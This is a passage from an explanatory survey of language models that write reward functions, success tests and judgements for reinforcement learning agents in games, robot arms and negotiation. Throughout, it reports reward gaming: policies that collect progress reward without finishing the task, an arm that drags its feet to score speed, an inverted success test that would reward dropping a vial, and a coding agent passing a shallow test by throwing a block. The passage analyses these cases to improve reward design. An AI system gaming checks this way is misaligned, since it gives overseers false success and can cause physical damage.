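|---|---|
| Forward, from Φ = 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.99 × 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.089 |
| Back, from Φ = 1.1 to 1.0 | 0.99 × 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.11 |
| Taking the diamond, from Φ = 2 to 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Walking back and forth now loses a little reward on every round trip. The successful agent's discounted bonuses add up to zero, so its return is the discounted value of the diamond, 0.82. The bonuses of an agent that wanders forever also add up to zero, but it never gets the diamond, so its return is zero.

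The rule in *Auto MC-Reward* can't express this reward. The last step has to subtract all the potential the agent has built up, which is 2 here, but a progress reward must stay between -0.1 and 0.1.

*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) protects against loops in another way. A language model splits the task into subgoals, and a vision-language model estimates the robot's progress from images. The reward depends on the highest estimate so far, so repeating old progress earns nothing. But a single false reading can cut off the reward. If the vision-language model reports 90% when the robot is actually at 30%, the robot gets no more reward for progress until an estimate goes above 90%.

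The problem extends beyond games and robots to training language models. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that simple rewards for partial progress are often biased and lead to suboptimal policies.

### Measuring progress stage by stage

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had a language model write the potential instead of the reward. They tested the idea on simulated robot arms. In a single response, GPT-4o does three things:

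1. It splits the task into stages with short names, such as "move to object" and "grasp object".
2. It writes a function that works out the current stage from the positions of the robot and the objects.
3. It writes a progress function Φ, which adds the number of completed stages to a score between 0 and 1 for the current one.

An arm halfway through its third stage should therefore have a progress of 2.5. The reward at each step is the potential-based bonus calculated from Φ, plus a bonus if the task is complete.

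The policy also receives the name of the current stage, encoded as a list of numbers, as part of its input.

The tests used the MetaWorld and ManiSkill benchmarks, with five training runs per task. The method beat the earlier systems on nearly every task. On two of the harder ones, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time, while the other methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. The comparison included Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the whole reward, and the expert-written rewards that come with the benchmarks, but not Eureka.

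The experiment most relevant to long-term goals used the progress score itself as the reward, instead of the change in potential. The success rate rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The policy was learning to collect reward for progress without finishing the task, as in the arithmetic above.

An example progress function in the paper shows how this can happen. The task is to pick up an object and move it to a goal.

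| Stage | What the score should measure | What the code measures |
|---|---|---|
| Move to object | Share of the distance covered | Zero unless the object moves, because the code uses the hand's current position for both distances |
| Grasp object | How far the object has risen | How high the hand is, with or without the object |
| Move to goal | Share of the distance covered | Distance left compared with distance travelled, which gives a very low score just after the lift |
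| Release object | Completion | Total progress of 1, although the previous stage can reach almost 3 |

If this function were the reward, an arm would earn 1 per step after completing the task, about 1.69 per step for holding its empty hand 30 centimetres above the object, and more than 2 per step for holding the object just short of the goal.

The same function does much less harm when used as a potential. If its conditions are met, the policy invariance theorem holds for any fixed potential, even a badly written one. The arm can't gain reward by hovering, because keeping the potential at 1.69 gives a shaping reward of −0.0169 per step when γ is 0.99.

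Zhang and colleagues also repeat an older proof that shows the effect of a bad potential. For an agent that stores a value for each action in each state, adding the shaping reward is equivalent to raising its initial estimates by Φ(s). The progress function therefore acts as a first guess about which states are valuable. A good guess saves time. If the guess is bad, the agent gradually corrects it through experience, but this could take very long. The proof doesn't cover the neural networks in these experiments.

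The theorem protects only the success test, which someone still has to get right. In the example prompt, success means the object is within 0.07 of its target position. GPT-4o's plan includes releasing the object, but an arm still holding it at the target also passes the test.

### Learning skills one at a time

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave each stage its own policy. It used Craftax, a fast, simplified game that resembles Minecraft. The policies get a symbolic description of their surroundings instead of images. Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of the game, guarantees at least one diamond on every map.

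GPT-5 reads the game manual and proposes skills, such as collecting stone or making a stone pickaxe. Each skill has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which are true once it succeeds. Making a stone pickaxe, for example, requires wood, stone and a nearby crafting table. A planning program uses these conditions to put the skills in order, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for each one. Once a skill succeeds in 30% of attempts, training moves on to the next.

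The language model also writes the code that tests whether a skill is complete and the reward for learning it. The example reward for the stone pickaxe pays for a better pickaxe and adds

0.01 × (previous distance to the table − current distance).

This bonus is a difference, so walking away cancels almost everything the agent earned by approaching.

When each skill has its own reward, a policy can succeed at its skill but leave the agent in a bad position for the next one. For example, the policy for collecting iron could rush to the ore and end up nearly dead beside a monster. SCALAR therefore continues to train earlier policies and includes the rewards of later skills in their returns, so an iron policy that leaves the agent in a bad position gets a lower return.

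This protection weakens when the later reward is many steps away. The version with the simplest network uses a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 500 steps ahead keeps less than 1% of its value. Entering the dungeon in the full game takes about 500 steps, so success at tasks deep inside the dungeon has little influence on the skills at the start.

The model first listed 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron as the requirements for a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 are enough. The researchers attribute such errors to the model's knowledge of similar games. To correct them, SCALAR gives the language model records of the first ten successful attempts at a skill. The records include every step, because comparing only the start and end can mislead. For example, if a tool needs 3 iron and the plan supplies 2, the policy will succeed only when it happens to find another piece nearby, and the full record shows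 it picking up that piece.

SCALAR can also save the state of the game when a skill's preconditions first hold, and start later attempts from there. Without these saves, the agent spends nearly all its time in the full game repeating the early skills. With frequent restarts from the save, over 60% of training steps go to the current skill. But when training restarted from the save 99.9% of the time, the policies did 12 to 18 percentage points worse in new worlds than in training, probably because they had learned one particular map.

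Zabounidis and colleagues trained all systems for a billion steps. The last row of this table removes both the saved games and the corrections:

| System | Diamond (Classic) | Eat a plant (Classic) | Enter the dungeon | Enter the Gnomish Mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard method for each task | 46.9% | 55.3% | 96.5% | 0% |
| SCALAR | 88.2% | 91.7% | 58.4% | 9.1% |
| SCALAR without saved games | 88.2% | 90.7% | 58.9% | 1.3% |
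| SCALAR without saved games or corrections | 67.3% | 0% | 22.9% | 0% |

Part of SCALAR's advantage in finding diamonds comes from focusing on them. The standard methods received the same reward for every achievement in the game, including making swords, which doesn't help find diamonds. The comparison doesn't show how well those methods would do if rewarded only for the steps leading to diamonds. The effect of the corrections is clearer, since they raised SCALAR's own diamond rate from 67.3% to 88.2%.

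The saved games matter most for the Gnomish Mines, a deeper level of the full game. The standard methods did not use saved games, so the fairer comparison is between their 0% and SCALAR's 1.3% without them.

### Choosing the right stages

Splitting a task into stages gives the agent something to learn from, but the result then depends on whether the list of stages is right. SCALAR's results for eating a plant and entering the dungeon show two ways a list can be incomplete.

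A plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the agent has to sleep, eat and drink to survive until then. The manual doesn't mention this, and the first list of skills left it out. SCALAR never succeeded without corrections. With them, the language model could see what successful agents had done to stay alive, and the success rate rose above 90%.

SCALAR, however, entered the dungeon in only 58.4% of attempts, compared with 86.6% for a standard method with the same type of network. An agent can reach the dungeon without fighting zombies and skeletons on the surface, so SCALAR never learned to fight them. The other agents got rewards for these fights, and the practice helped them survive. Records of successful attempts show that combat isn't strictly necessary, because some agents get through without it, but they don't show that it makes success more likely.

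The analysis of failures in *Auto MC-Reward* has a different limitation, which is that it covers only the last 32 steps. Those steps would show a zombie killing the agent, but not that the agent should have practised fighting or found food much earlier. Reading complete records of both successes and failures might help with both problems. SCALAR does analyse failures, but only when a skill doesn't reach the required success rate.

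The order of the stages can also be wrong. SCALAR's agent kills the eight orcs that guard progress to the Gnomish Mines and then looks for the entrance, although searching while fighting would be quicker. *StructRL* (2026), a system for training robots, has a language model put subtasks into groups instead. The robot can complete the subtasks within a group in any order, but must finish each group before the next one counts.

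Under the conditions of the theorem, bad stages in the progress reward model can slow learning but can't make an unfinished task the best outcome. SCALAR has no such guarantee. If a skill's completion test is wrong, the skill's policy learns to pass the wrong test, and the rewards of later skills may be too distant to correct the policy.

But SCALAR can recover from wrong quantities. When the researchers changed the game so that a crafting table required more wood, SCALAR's diamond rate fell to 0.7%. After the language model used new records to update the requirements, the rate rose to 86.7%. When an iron pickaxe required two pieces of iron instead of one, the same process raised the rate from 5.4% to 86.1%.

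These tests kept the basic structure of the game, in which wood leads to tools and tools lead to mining. GPT-5 had already learned that structure from similar games. Zabounidis and colleagues did not test a game where that structure does not hold, so it is unknown whether SCALAR could discover that it needs a different set of stages.

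## Physical robots: safety requirements missing from the instruction

A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage, but a fall can break a real one. Motors overheat, gears wear out, and a gripper can crush what it holds. An instruction such as "move the block" leaves out these risks. Most people would understand that the robot should also avoid damaging the block, the table or itself, but a reward function includes these requirements only if its author wrote them in.

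Suppose a reward function gives a reward at every step a block is near its target. One arm lifts the block and sets it down carefully, while another slams into it and knocks it into place a second sooner. The second arm gets more total reward because it starts collecting earlier, and in a simulator that doesn't model damage, the collision doesn't lower its reward. A task metric that checks only where the block ends up would give both arms the same score.

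Robots usually learn in simulators because trial and error takes too many attempts to carry out on real hardware. Researchers then copy the trained policy to the robot, so a missing safety requirement may go unnoticed until the policy controls a machine that can break.

### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had a language model choose the numbers for reward terms that people had already written. GPT-4 first turns the user's request into a description of the movement by filling in a form. The form for a four-legged robot has lines for the height and tilt of the torso, the walking speed and the position of each foot. GPT-4 then translates the description into calls to a fixed set of functions, which set the targets in a reward of this form:

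reward = −(w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + …)

Each error grows with the gap between a quantity, such as torso height, and its target. The weights w control how much each error matters.

The system uses a planner instead of training a policy. The planner simulates possible movements, picks the sequence with the highest total reward, carries out the first action and then plans again. The user sees the result almost immediately and can ask for changes.

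The researchers tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine with a four-legged robot and eight with an arm and a Shadow Hand. The system solved 90% of them, compared with 50% when GPT-4 instead wrote a control program out of ready-made skills. The form also helped. Without it, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for an open drawer but left out the reward for moving the hand to the handle.

Users could correct misunderstandings during a session. In one session, a user got the four-legged robot to stand on its hind legs and then asked for a moonwalk. The first attempt was wrong, so the user explained that a moonwalk means moving backwards while the feet swing as if walking forwards.

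The form for the robot hand has lines for where the palm and the objects should go, how far to turn or lift the objects, and whether a drawer or tap should be open. It has no line for force or speed, so a request to handle an apple gently can't be entered on it. The prompts also tell GPT-4 to assume that the robot can do anything and not to add steps that aren't in the plan, such as stopping the robot, which is convenient in a simulator but a poor approach for a real arm.

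When Yu and colleagues moved to a real arm, the planner's movements were too fast and forceful for the hardware, so they used their knowledge of the robot to write an extra reward term by hand. The term penalises the hand and joints for exceeding set speeds and encourages the robot to move objects slowly. With this term, the arm could push and grasp objects.

### Writing the whole reward

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes the entire reward function without a template, using a short description of the robot and its surroundings written as Python code. If the reward code crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero. In some tests, the prompt also included a working reward for a similar task.

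The researchers compared these rewards with expert-written ones on 17 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing a chair. On 13 of the 17, policies trained on the generated rewards did about as well as or better than those trained on the expert rewards, in both success rate and learning speed. The training settings had been tuned for the expert rewards.

GPT-4 also wrote rewards for six movements by two simple robots, including a backflip. The researchers judged the movements from videos and counted 94–100% of attempts as successful. In a demonstration outside the simulator, policies trained on generated rewards controlled a Franka Panda arm that picked up and stacked cubes.

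As in Eureka's humanoid experiment, a user can comment on a video of the robot after each round of training. The instruction to make the four-legged "ant" lie down didn't specify which side should face up, and the first policy left it the wrong way up. After a comment about the torso, the next policy made it lie the right way up.

Two rounds of comments also raised the success rate for stacking cubes from zero to almost 100% when the first reward came from a prompt with an example. The improvement was smaller when the prompt had no example. The researchers acted as the users, looking only at videos and learning curves, so it is unclear how well people outside the project would do.

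Xie and colleagues also discuss a hypothetical robot that has to open a cabinet. It could pull the handle or the edge of the door. Both work, but pulling the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. A user who sees the robot pull the edge can say "use the door handles", and the next reward function can include that requirement.

This works well if the user first sees the mistake in a simulator. On a real cabinet, the robot may do damage before the user sees the mistake. Some problems are also hard to see, since a video doesn't show how hard a gripper squeezes or how hot a motor gets.

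### Range and safety

Free-form code can cover more tasks than templates can. When Xie and colleagues adapted the template approach to reinforcement learning, it worked on only two of the seven tasks in one of their benchmarks. The template approach represented each object by a single point, which isn't enough for something like a chair, while free-form code could use the object's whole surface.

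A template is easier to check, because people have written every term in it. If they add a speed limit, it can apply to every later task. But a template limits only what the reward can specify, and the robot may still achieve it in a harmful way. A planner following a template reward produced the violent movements that Yu and colleagues had to suppress.

With free-form code, someone has to check each new program, including the sizes of its penalties. One of the printed *Text2Reward* programs, for lifting a cube, penalises large movements. An action is a list of seven numbers between −1 and 1, and the penalty is 0.01 times the length of that list as a vector. The penalty is therefore at most 0.01 × √7 ≈ 0.026 per step, while holding the cube earns 0.2 per step, so grasping the cube one step sooner outweighs the penalty for seven steps of the largest possible movements. A reader could easily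 mistake this penalty for a safeguard, although it has little effect. The expert reward for the same task has no such penalty.

Leaving out a requirement can make a reward look better. On a door-opening task, GPT-4's reward omitted the final stage of the expert's reward, in which the robot steadies the door, and the policy learned faster as a result. Faster learning can therefore mean either that a reward is better designed or that it requires less.

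### Putting safety into the prompt

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the Eureka search to physical robots. Eureka selects rewards by how well the policies trained on them score in simulation, and a policy can often score higher by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally. The search therefore tends to discard rewards with safety penalties.

DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the prompt. In the main experiment, the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, had to run at exactly 2 metres per second. According to the prompt, the policy will control a real robot and should be steady, keeping the torso level and about 0.34 metres above the ground and moving the legs smoothly within their joint limits.

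GPT-4 responded with a reward that multiplies five components:

reward = speed × height × level torso × joint limits × smoothness

Each component has a maximum of 1. The speed component is e^(−|speed − 2|), and the joint component drops to 0 if any joint goes past its limit.

Multiplying the reward components keeps the robot from being too cautious. A robot that stands still in perfect posture earns e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 out of 1. Adding the components would give it 4.14 out of 5 and little reason to run. Multiplying also prevents speed from making up for a dangerous posture, because a robot with a joint past its limit earns nothing on that step.

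To measure the effect of the instruction, Ma and colleagues ran the search with and without it, using the same fixed simulator physics:

| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With the safety instruction | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Without it | 1.83 | 0 |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot learned to run while dragging three feet and a hip along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. The reward penalised abrupt changes in action and fast rotation of the body, but neither penalty ruled out dragging. This reward produced faster running in simulation than the reward written with the instruction, so choosing between them by simulated speed would have favoured the one that failed on the real robot.

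All five components correspond to things the prompt had listed, so a person who knew the robot had already identified what they should cover. GPT-4 turned the list into formulas that worked together, but this isn't strong evidence that it knows what is safe for a robot.

The generated code can also change the meaning of a requirement in the prompt. In another experiment, a robot hand had to turn a cube. The prompt gave a target speed of about 0.25 radians per second "for safety" but allowed faster rotation. In the printed reward, the component for rotation is 0.25 at that speed and 0.78 at four times that speed, so the reward encourages the faster rotation that the prompt only allowed. The program also defines a weight for an angular velocity penalty but never uses it.

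DrEureka's best policy turned the real cube by 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, nearly twice the requested speed, without dropping it. A policy trained with a human-designed setup also held the cube for the full 20 seconds but turned it by only 3.24 radians. On average, DrEureka's policies were faster than the human-designed one but less reliable, turning the cube by 4.67 radians and holding it for 16.3 seconds.

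### Choosing the simulated physics

A good reward can't prepare a policy for a floor that is more slippery than the simulated one. Researchers therefore use domain randomization, training the policy in many versions of the simulator with different friction, weights and motor strengths. The policy may fail on the real robot if the ranges of these values are too narrow, and it may not learn at all if they are too wide.

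DrEureka chooses the ranges in three steps:

1. It takes the policy trained on the new reward and tests it in the simulator, changing one physical setting at a time.
2. For each setting, it records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 gets these limits and decides which settings to vary and by how much.

One of GPT-4's answers for the running robot included these ranges:

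| Setting | Values tested | Limits given to GPT-4 | Range GPT-4 chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

GPT-4 explained the small changes in gravity as a stand-in for gentle slopes. The tests hadn't narrowed the range for friction, so GPT-4 did all the narrowing. Because the tests change one setting at a time, they can't reveal a dangerous combination, such as a heavy load on a slippery floor.

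GPT-4 wrote 16 such sets of ranges, and Ma and colleagues trained policies on each. They then tested the policies on a real Go1 on a 5-metre track. Every row below except the first uses DrEureka's reward:

| How the physics was chosen | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
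| Human-designed ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| No variation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| The full range between the tested limits | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Random ranges within the tested limits | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4 without the tested limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |

With human-designed physics ranges, the policy trained on the generated reward was hardly faster than the one trained on the human reward (1.35 against 1.32), so most of the gain in speed came from the choice of physics ranges. GPT-4's general knowledge of physics was not enough to choose them safely, as the last row shows. Without the tested limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the cut-off that protects the motors.

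The average of 16 is the better guide to what a new user could expect. The policies learned under different physics, so their simulation scores are not comparable, and Ma and colleagues had to run all of them on the real robot to identify the best one. With a larger or more fragile robot, running them all could be dangerous.

They also tested the best policy on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet, where it did at least as well as the human-designed one. In a harder experiment, the robot had to balance on a yoga ball. The simulator could only model a rigid ball, so they told GPT-4 in the prompt that the real one was soft and bouncy. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on for 15.4 seconds on average, with a person holding a leash in case it fell. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it kept going for more than four minutes.

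### One author for the reward and the test

The three systems above relied on people, or on tests written by people, to judge whether the robot had succeeded. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) presents ARCHIE, a system that uses GPT-4 for part of this judgment. Users describe a task in words and state what counts as success and failure. GPT-4 then writes the reward and the code that tests for both outcomes, and training uses that reward without revision.

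ARCHIE also fixes the size of the final reward, so that an agent can't earn more by collecting bonuses than by finishing. This was the problem with the fixed weights in the Minecraft system. When the success test passes, the agent receives

10 × T × max(B, 1),

where T is the maximum number of steps in an attempt and B is the sum of the positive rewards on that step. In the experiments T was 1,000. An arm that earns 2 per step for touching an object could collect at most 2,000 in an attempt, while finishing the task would pay 20,000.

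The researchers compared this rule with rewards that GPT-4 wrote freely, using three simple tasks in a two-dimensional simulator. Agents trained under the rule solved all three consistently, while those trained on the freely written rewards were much less reliable. The researchers then tested ARCHIE on ten simulated tasks for the two-armed ABB YuMi robot and demonstrated some of the results on the real machine. ARCHIE's success rates were high on most tasks, whereas agents trained with simple rewards based only on distance solved just a few.

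A final reward of at least 10,000 makes the success test by far the most important part of the program. If the test is wrong, the agent is rewarded heavily for doing the wrong thing. When a person supplies the metric, as in Eureka, a bad reward usually gets a low score. When one model writes both the reward and the test, the same misunderstanding can affect both, and training can look successful even when the agent has learned the wrong behavior.

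The programs that Turcato and colleagues print differ from the instructions in several places. In two of the ten tasks, the robot is told not to touch a particular object. It has to lift a vial out of a carrier without touching the carrier, and push a tower of two cubes without touching the top one. Neither program checks for the forbidden contact, although the prompt advised GPT-4 to penalise such contact. The vial program looks up the carrier's position but never uses it.

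In both cases, the user put the ban in the general description but not in the conditions for success or failure. In another task, the user listed moving a red cube as a failure, and GPT-4 included that condition in both the reward and the failure test. Two omissions are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that users should state a safety requirement as a condition for failure and not just as advice.

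The program for putting a vial into a centrifuge has a more serious error. The robot should lower the vial to 0.08 metres while keeping both fingers on it. Letting go, or moving the vial more than 4 centimetres sideways, counts as failure. The printed success test does this:

| Step in the code | Result |
|---|---|
| Check for failure | True if the robot has let go or moved the vial too far |
| Store the opposite as "failure condition" | True if nothing has gone wrong |
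| Require that "failure condition" is false | Success only if something *has* gone wrong |

As printed, the test passes only when the vial is low enough and the robot has failed. A robot that lowers the vial and drops it would receive the final reward of 10,000, while one that holds it correctly would not. The researchers may have introduced the error when preparing the paper. But if they trained with this version, a high success rate on this task would mean that the robot had learned to meet the failure condition.

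A few hand-made examples would catch this mistake before training. Someone could place a correctly held vial in the simulator, then a dropped one, and check that the test accepts the first and rejects the second. This takes little time, but the examples need to come from a person, or at least from some source other than the model that wrote the test.

### Success without smooth movement

In a Stanford course project, two students had GPT-4o write rewards for a simulated robot arm, either in a single draft or with revisions in the style of Eureka. They measured success and rough movement separately, and also how closely the reward for an attempt correlated with success.

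In one task, the arm had to slide an object to a target. GPT-4o's first reward combined the distance to the target with a small penalty for large actions, and gave no bonus for success. The reward was therefore almost as high when the object stopped just short of the target as when it reached it. The correlation was only 0.28, and the arm succeeded in 14% of attempts. After the revisions, the correlation rose to 0.87 and the success rate to 64%.

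The other task was to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. The students added a small penalty that kept the policy close to one trained only on a sparse reward for success. The success rate rose from 52% to 93%, but violations for abrupt motion, where the arm's command changed too much from one step to the next, rose from 24.4% to 57.5%. Although this was their best result by success rate, an engineer worried about worn gears or a fragile object might prefer the earlier policy.

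They also tried penalising rough movement directly:

| Task and reward | Success | Commands too large | Abrupt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding, revised reward | 64% | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| Sliding, with physical penalties | 62% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Pick-and-place, revised reward | 52% | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| Pick-and-place, with physical penalties | 3% | 59.2% | 0.1% |

The penalties worked well for sliding, but with penalties of the same strength, the arm almost never completed the pick-and-place task. They didn't make that arm safe either. Abrupt changes in its commands nearly disappeared, but the share of commands that were too large almost quadrupled. One possible explanation is that holding a command constant near the maximum avoids abrupt changes, even though the command is too large.

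The project covers only two simulated tasks and infers safety from the commands sent to the arm, without measuring forces or damage. It does show that someone who adds a safety penalty has to check whether the robot can still do the task and whether the penalty has moved the problem elsewhere.

### Control programs without a reward

A language model can also write the robot's control program directly, with no reward function or training, but GPT-4 did this poorly. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, it did well mainly on tasks close to the ready-made skills or the examples in the prompt. Turcato and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten control programs for each of their ten tasks, and none of the programs solved its task.

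Those results are a poor guide to the coding agents of 2026, which are much better programmers and can run a program, check the result and rewrite it. Direct control also has a safety advantage, because a programmer can build in a speed limit that the rest of the program can't override. In a reward function, a speed limit is usually just a penalty, so training will favor exceeding it whenever the extra reward for going faster outweighs the penalty.

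However, removing the reward doesn't supply the requirements missing from the instruction. A coding agent that has to move a block still needs information about how hard it may grip and what it must not hit. If the agent revises its program until it passes a test that checks only where the block ends up, a program that throws the block can pass. If the agent also wrote the test, an error like the one in the centrifuge program could also go unnoticed.

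## NetHack and negotiation: rewards from a language model's judgements

Reward code can only use quantities that a program can compute. Someone who wants an agent to negotiate considerately may recognise that behaviour but would struggle to write a formula for it. A language model can instead read a description of what the agent did and judge the behaviour, and that judgement becomes the reward.

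### Code and judgements compared

Reward code runs almost instantly, but a language model is much slower to judge. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, trained agents for 2 billion steps in the dungeon game NetHack, which took about 20 hours. In that time, a small Llama model on its own graphics processor judged about 810,000 game messages, or one for every 2,500 steps. Judging every step at that rate would have taken more than five years. Practical systems therefore use the language model once per attempt, or have it judge a sample of moments and train a small, fast model to imitate its judgements.

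Using a language model's judgements as rewards can save the effort of searching for a good reward program. Eureka trains up to 400 policies to find one, while the two main systems below get their reward from a single prompt. Zheng and colleagues point out that systems that write code also need the simulator's source code or a detailed description of its variables, and that their code can't easily handle text or images.

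Reward functions written as code are easier to inspect than rewards based on a language model's judgements, because a programmer can read the code and notice a reversed sign. With judgements, only the prompt is readable. A reward model fitted to the judgements is a neural network, so the usual check is to list the situations it scores highest and lowest.

Code is also more consistent, because it always returns the same number for the same situation. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt. Fitting a model to the answers makes the reward repeatable, but the fitted model will also repeat any mistaken judgements it has learned.

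### One answer per negotiation

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, had GPT-3 judge whole attempts. The prompt joins four pieces of text:

1. A description of the task.
2. The user's aim, given as a few examples or a short description.
3. An account of what happened in the attempt.
4. A question asking whether the agent's behaviour fits the aim.

A hand-written program produces the third piece, which for a negotiation lists the offers and the final split. Another program looks for "Yes" or "No" in GPT-3's answer and turns it into a reward of 1 or 0. If it finds neither, training skips that attempt.

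The researchers mostly chose aims they could also state as exact rules, so they could check GPT-3's judgements. They used three kinds of game.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The agent played as the second player on behalf of imaginary users with different standards. One user rejected any offer below 30% of the money, another any offer below 60%, and a third anything except an even split.

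GPT-3 received either ten responses marked good or bad, or one example with a short explanation. With ten examples, it did about as well as a small neural network trained on them. With one example and an explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, but the network got worse because it couldn't use the explanation. When the researchers removed the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by 32% on average. A single rejected offer is consistent with many standards, so GPT-3 needs the explanation to identify the one the user has in mind.

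The second kind of game has two players with two actions each, so there are four possible outcomes. GPT-3 received the name of an aim but no examples. The aims were the highest total reward, equal rewards, Rawlsian fairness (the worse-off player gets as much as possible) and Pareto-optimality (neither player can gain without the other losing). GPT-3 first had to define the aim, and it got Rawlsian fairness partly wrong. Its accuracy also fell for most aims when the researchers shuffled the payoffs among the outcomes. They suspect that GPT-3 had seen the standard versions of these games in its training data.

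Even a correct judgement can miss what a user wants. In Chicken, one of the games, the players can get 2 each, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 0 each. Both 2–2 and 0–0 satisfy a request for equal rewards, but few people who ask for equality want both players to get nothing.

In the third game, called DealOrNoDeal, an agent named Alice negotiates with a partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, and a negotiation can last 100 steps. Kwon and colleagues trained Alice in four styles:

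- A versatile Alice never repeats a proposal.
- A stubborn Alice keeps repeating the same one.
- A competitive Alice gets more points than Bob.
- A push-over gets fewer.

GPT-3 didn't see these definitions. It got three example negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short reason.

The table gives average accuracy in each game, measured against the exact rules. The comparison judge is the small network, except in the four-outcome games, where it is GPT-3 without a stated aim.

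| Game | Comparison judge | GPT-3 as judge | Agents trained on GPT-3's judgements | Agents trained on the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Four-outcome games | 19% | 61% | 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 50% | 90% | 80% | 84% |

In the four-outcome games, the agents did better than GPT-3, their judge, because they had to find only one correct outcome. GPT-3 had to list every correct outcome and scored zero if it included a wrong one. In the negotiation, the network would have needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3.

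GPT-3's judgement replaced the points that Alice would normally earn from a deal, so a stubborn Alice could earn the full reward even when the negotiation ended without one. The stubborn Alice reached agreement in 82% of negotiations, compared with 98% for the versatile Alice. A user who asks for a stubborn negotiator presumably hopes for a better deal, but this reward doesn't measure how good the deal is.

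A programmer could also have written an exact rule as code. A pilot study with ten people tested aims that had no such rule. Each person chose a negotiating style, and some made up their own, such as "polite" or "ambitious". They picked three sample negotiations and explained whether each fitted the style. The researchers then trained one agent on those answers and another on the same answers with every yes and no reversed. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the first agent 3.72 for matching their style and the second 1.56.

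The examples clearly gave GPT-3 some information about what each person wanted. But an agent trained to do the opposite is easy to beat, and the study had no neutral agent or hand-written reward for comparison.

Kwon and colleagues also varied the prompt for the stubborn style. GPT-3's accuracy was 97% with the original prompt, 91% with synonyms such as "obstinate" and the rare "froward", and 93% with different example negotiations. It fell to 79% when they changed or removed the explanations. Replacing GPT-3 with the much smaller GPT-2 made the judgements 15% less accurate on average and the trained agents 49% less accurate.

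### Learning a reward from pairs of messages

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to judge single moments of NetHack rather than whole games. A game can last tens of thousands of steps, so a full account would be too long for the language models of 2023, and a single judgement at the end would be a very sparse reward.

NetHack's player explores a dungeon that is different in every game, fights monsters and collects items. On 10–20% of screens, the game prints a short message, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens." Motif turns these messages into a reward in three steps:

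1. Llama 2 reads two messages and chooses the one that shows better play, or neither. It did this for 500,000 pairs.
2. A small network learns to give each message a score r that fits those choices.
3. The agent trains on the scores, either alone or added to the game's own reward.

The standard prompt instructs Llama 2 to prefer agents that raise their game score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. Llama 2's input doesn't include the screen or the agent's actions.

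The second step assumes that the chance of preferring message a to message b depends on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Equal scores give each message a 50% probability of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring message 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log P over Llama 2's choices. When Llama 2 chose neither message, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible choices, which pulls the messages' scores together.

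The agent's reward for a message m is then

r(m) / N³ if r(m) is at or above the median score, and 0 otherwise,

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The division prevents the loops that troubled the Minecraft agents. A repeated message earns 1/8 of its first reward, then 1/27, so even endless repetition earns only about 1.2 times the first reward in total. Without the division, the agent got stuck trying to interact with weapons and armour, which Llama 2 considered useful but which its available actions couldn't handle.

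The median cut-off reduces noise, but it also removes every penalty. A message about kicking the player's kitten was among the lowest-scoring, yet the agent gets zero reward for it, the same as for a dull message.

### Results in NetHack

An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the game score itself. An agent trained on both scored higher still. The score-trained agent rushed downstairs for quick points and met monsters it was too weak to fight. Motif's agent killed more monsters, gained experience and lived longer.

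Llama 2's knowledge of the game also let it reward events that might lead to points later. Opening a door earns no points, but it often leads to places where points are available. The reward therefore worked somewhat like a potential in reward shaping, but without the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

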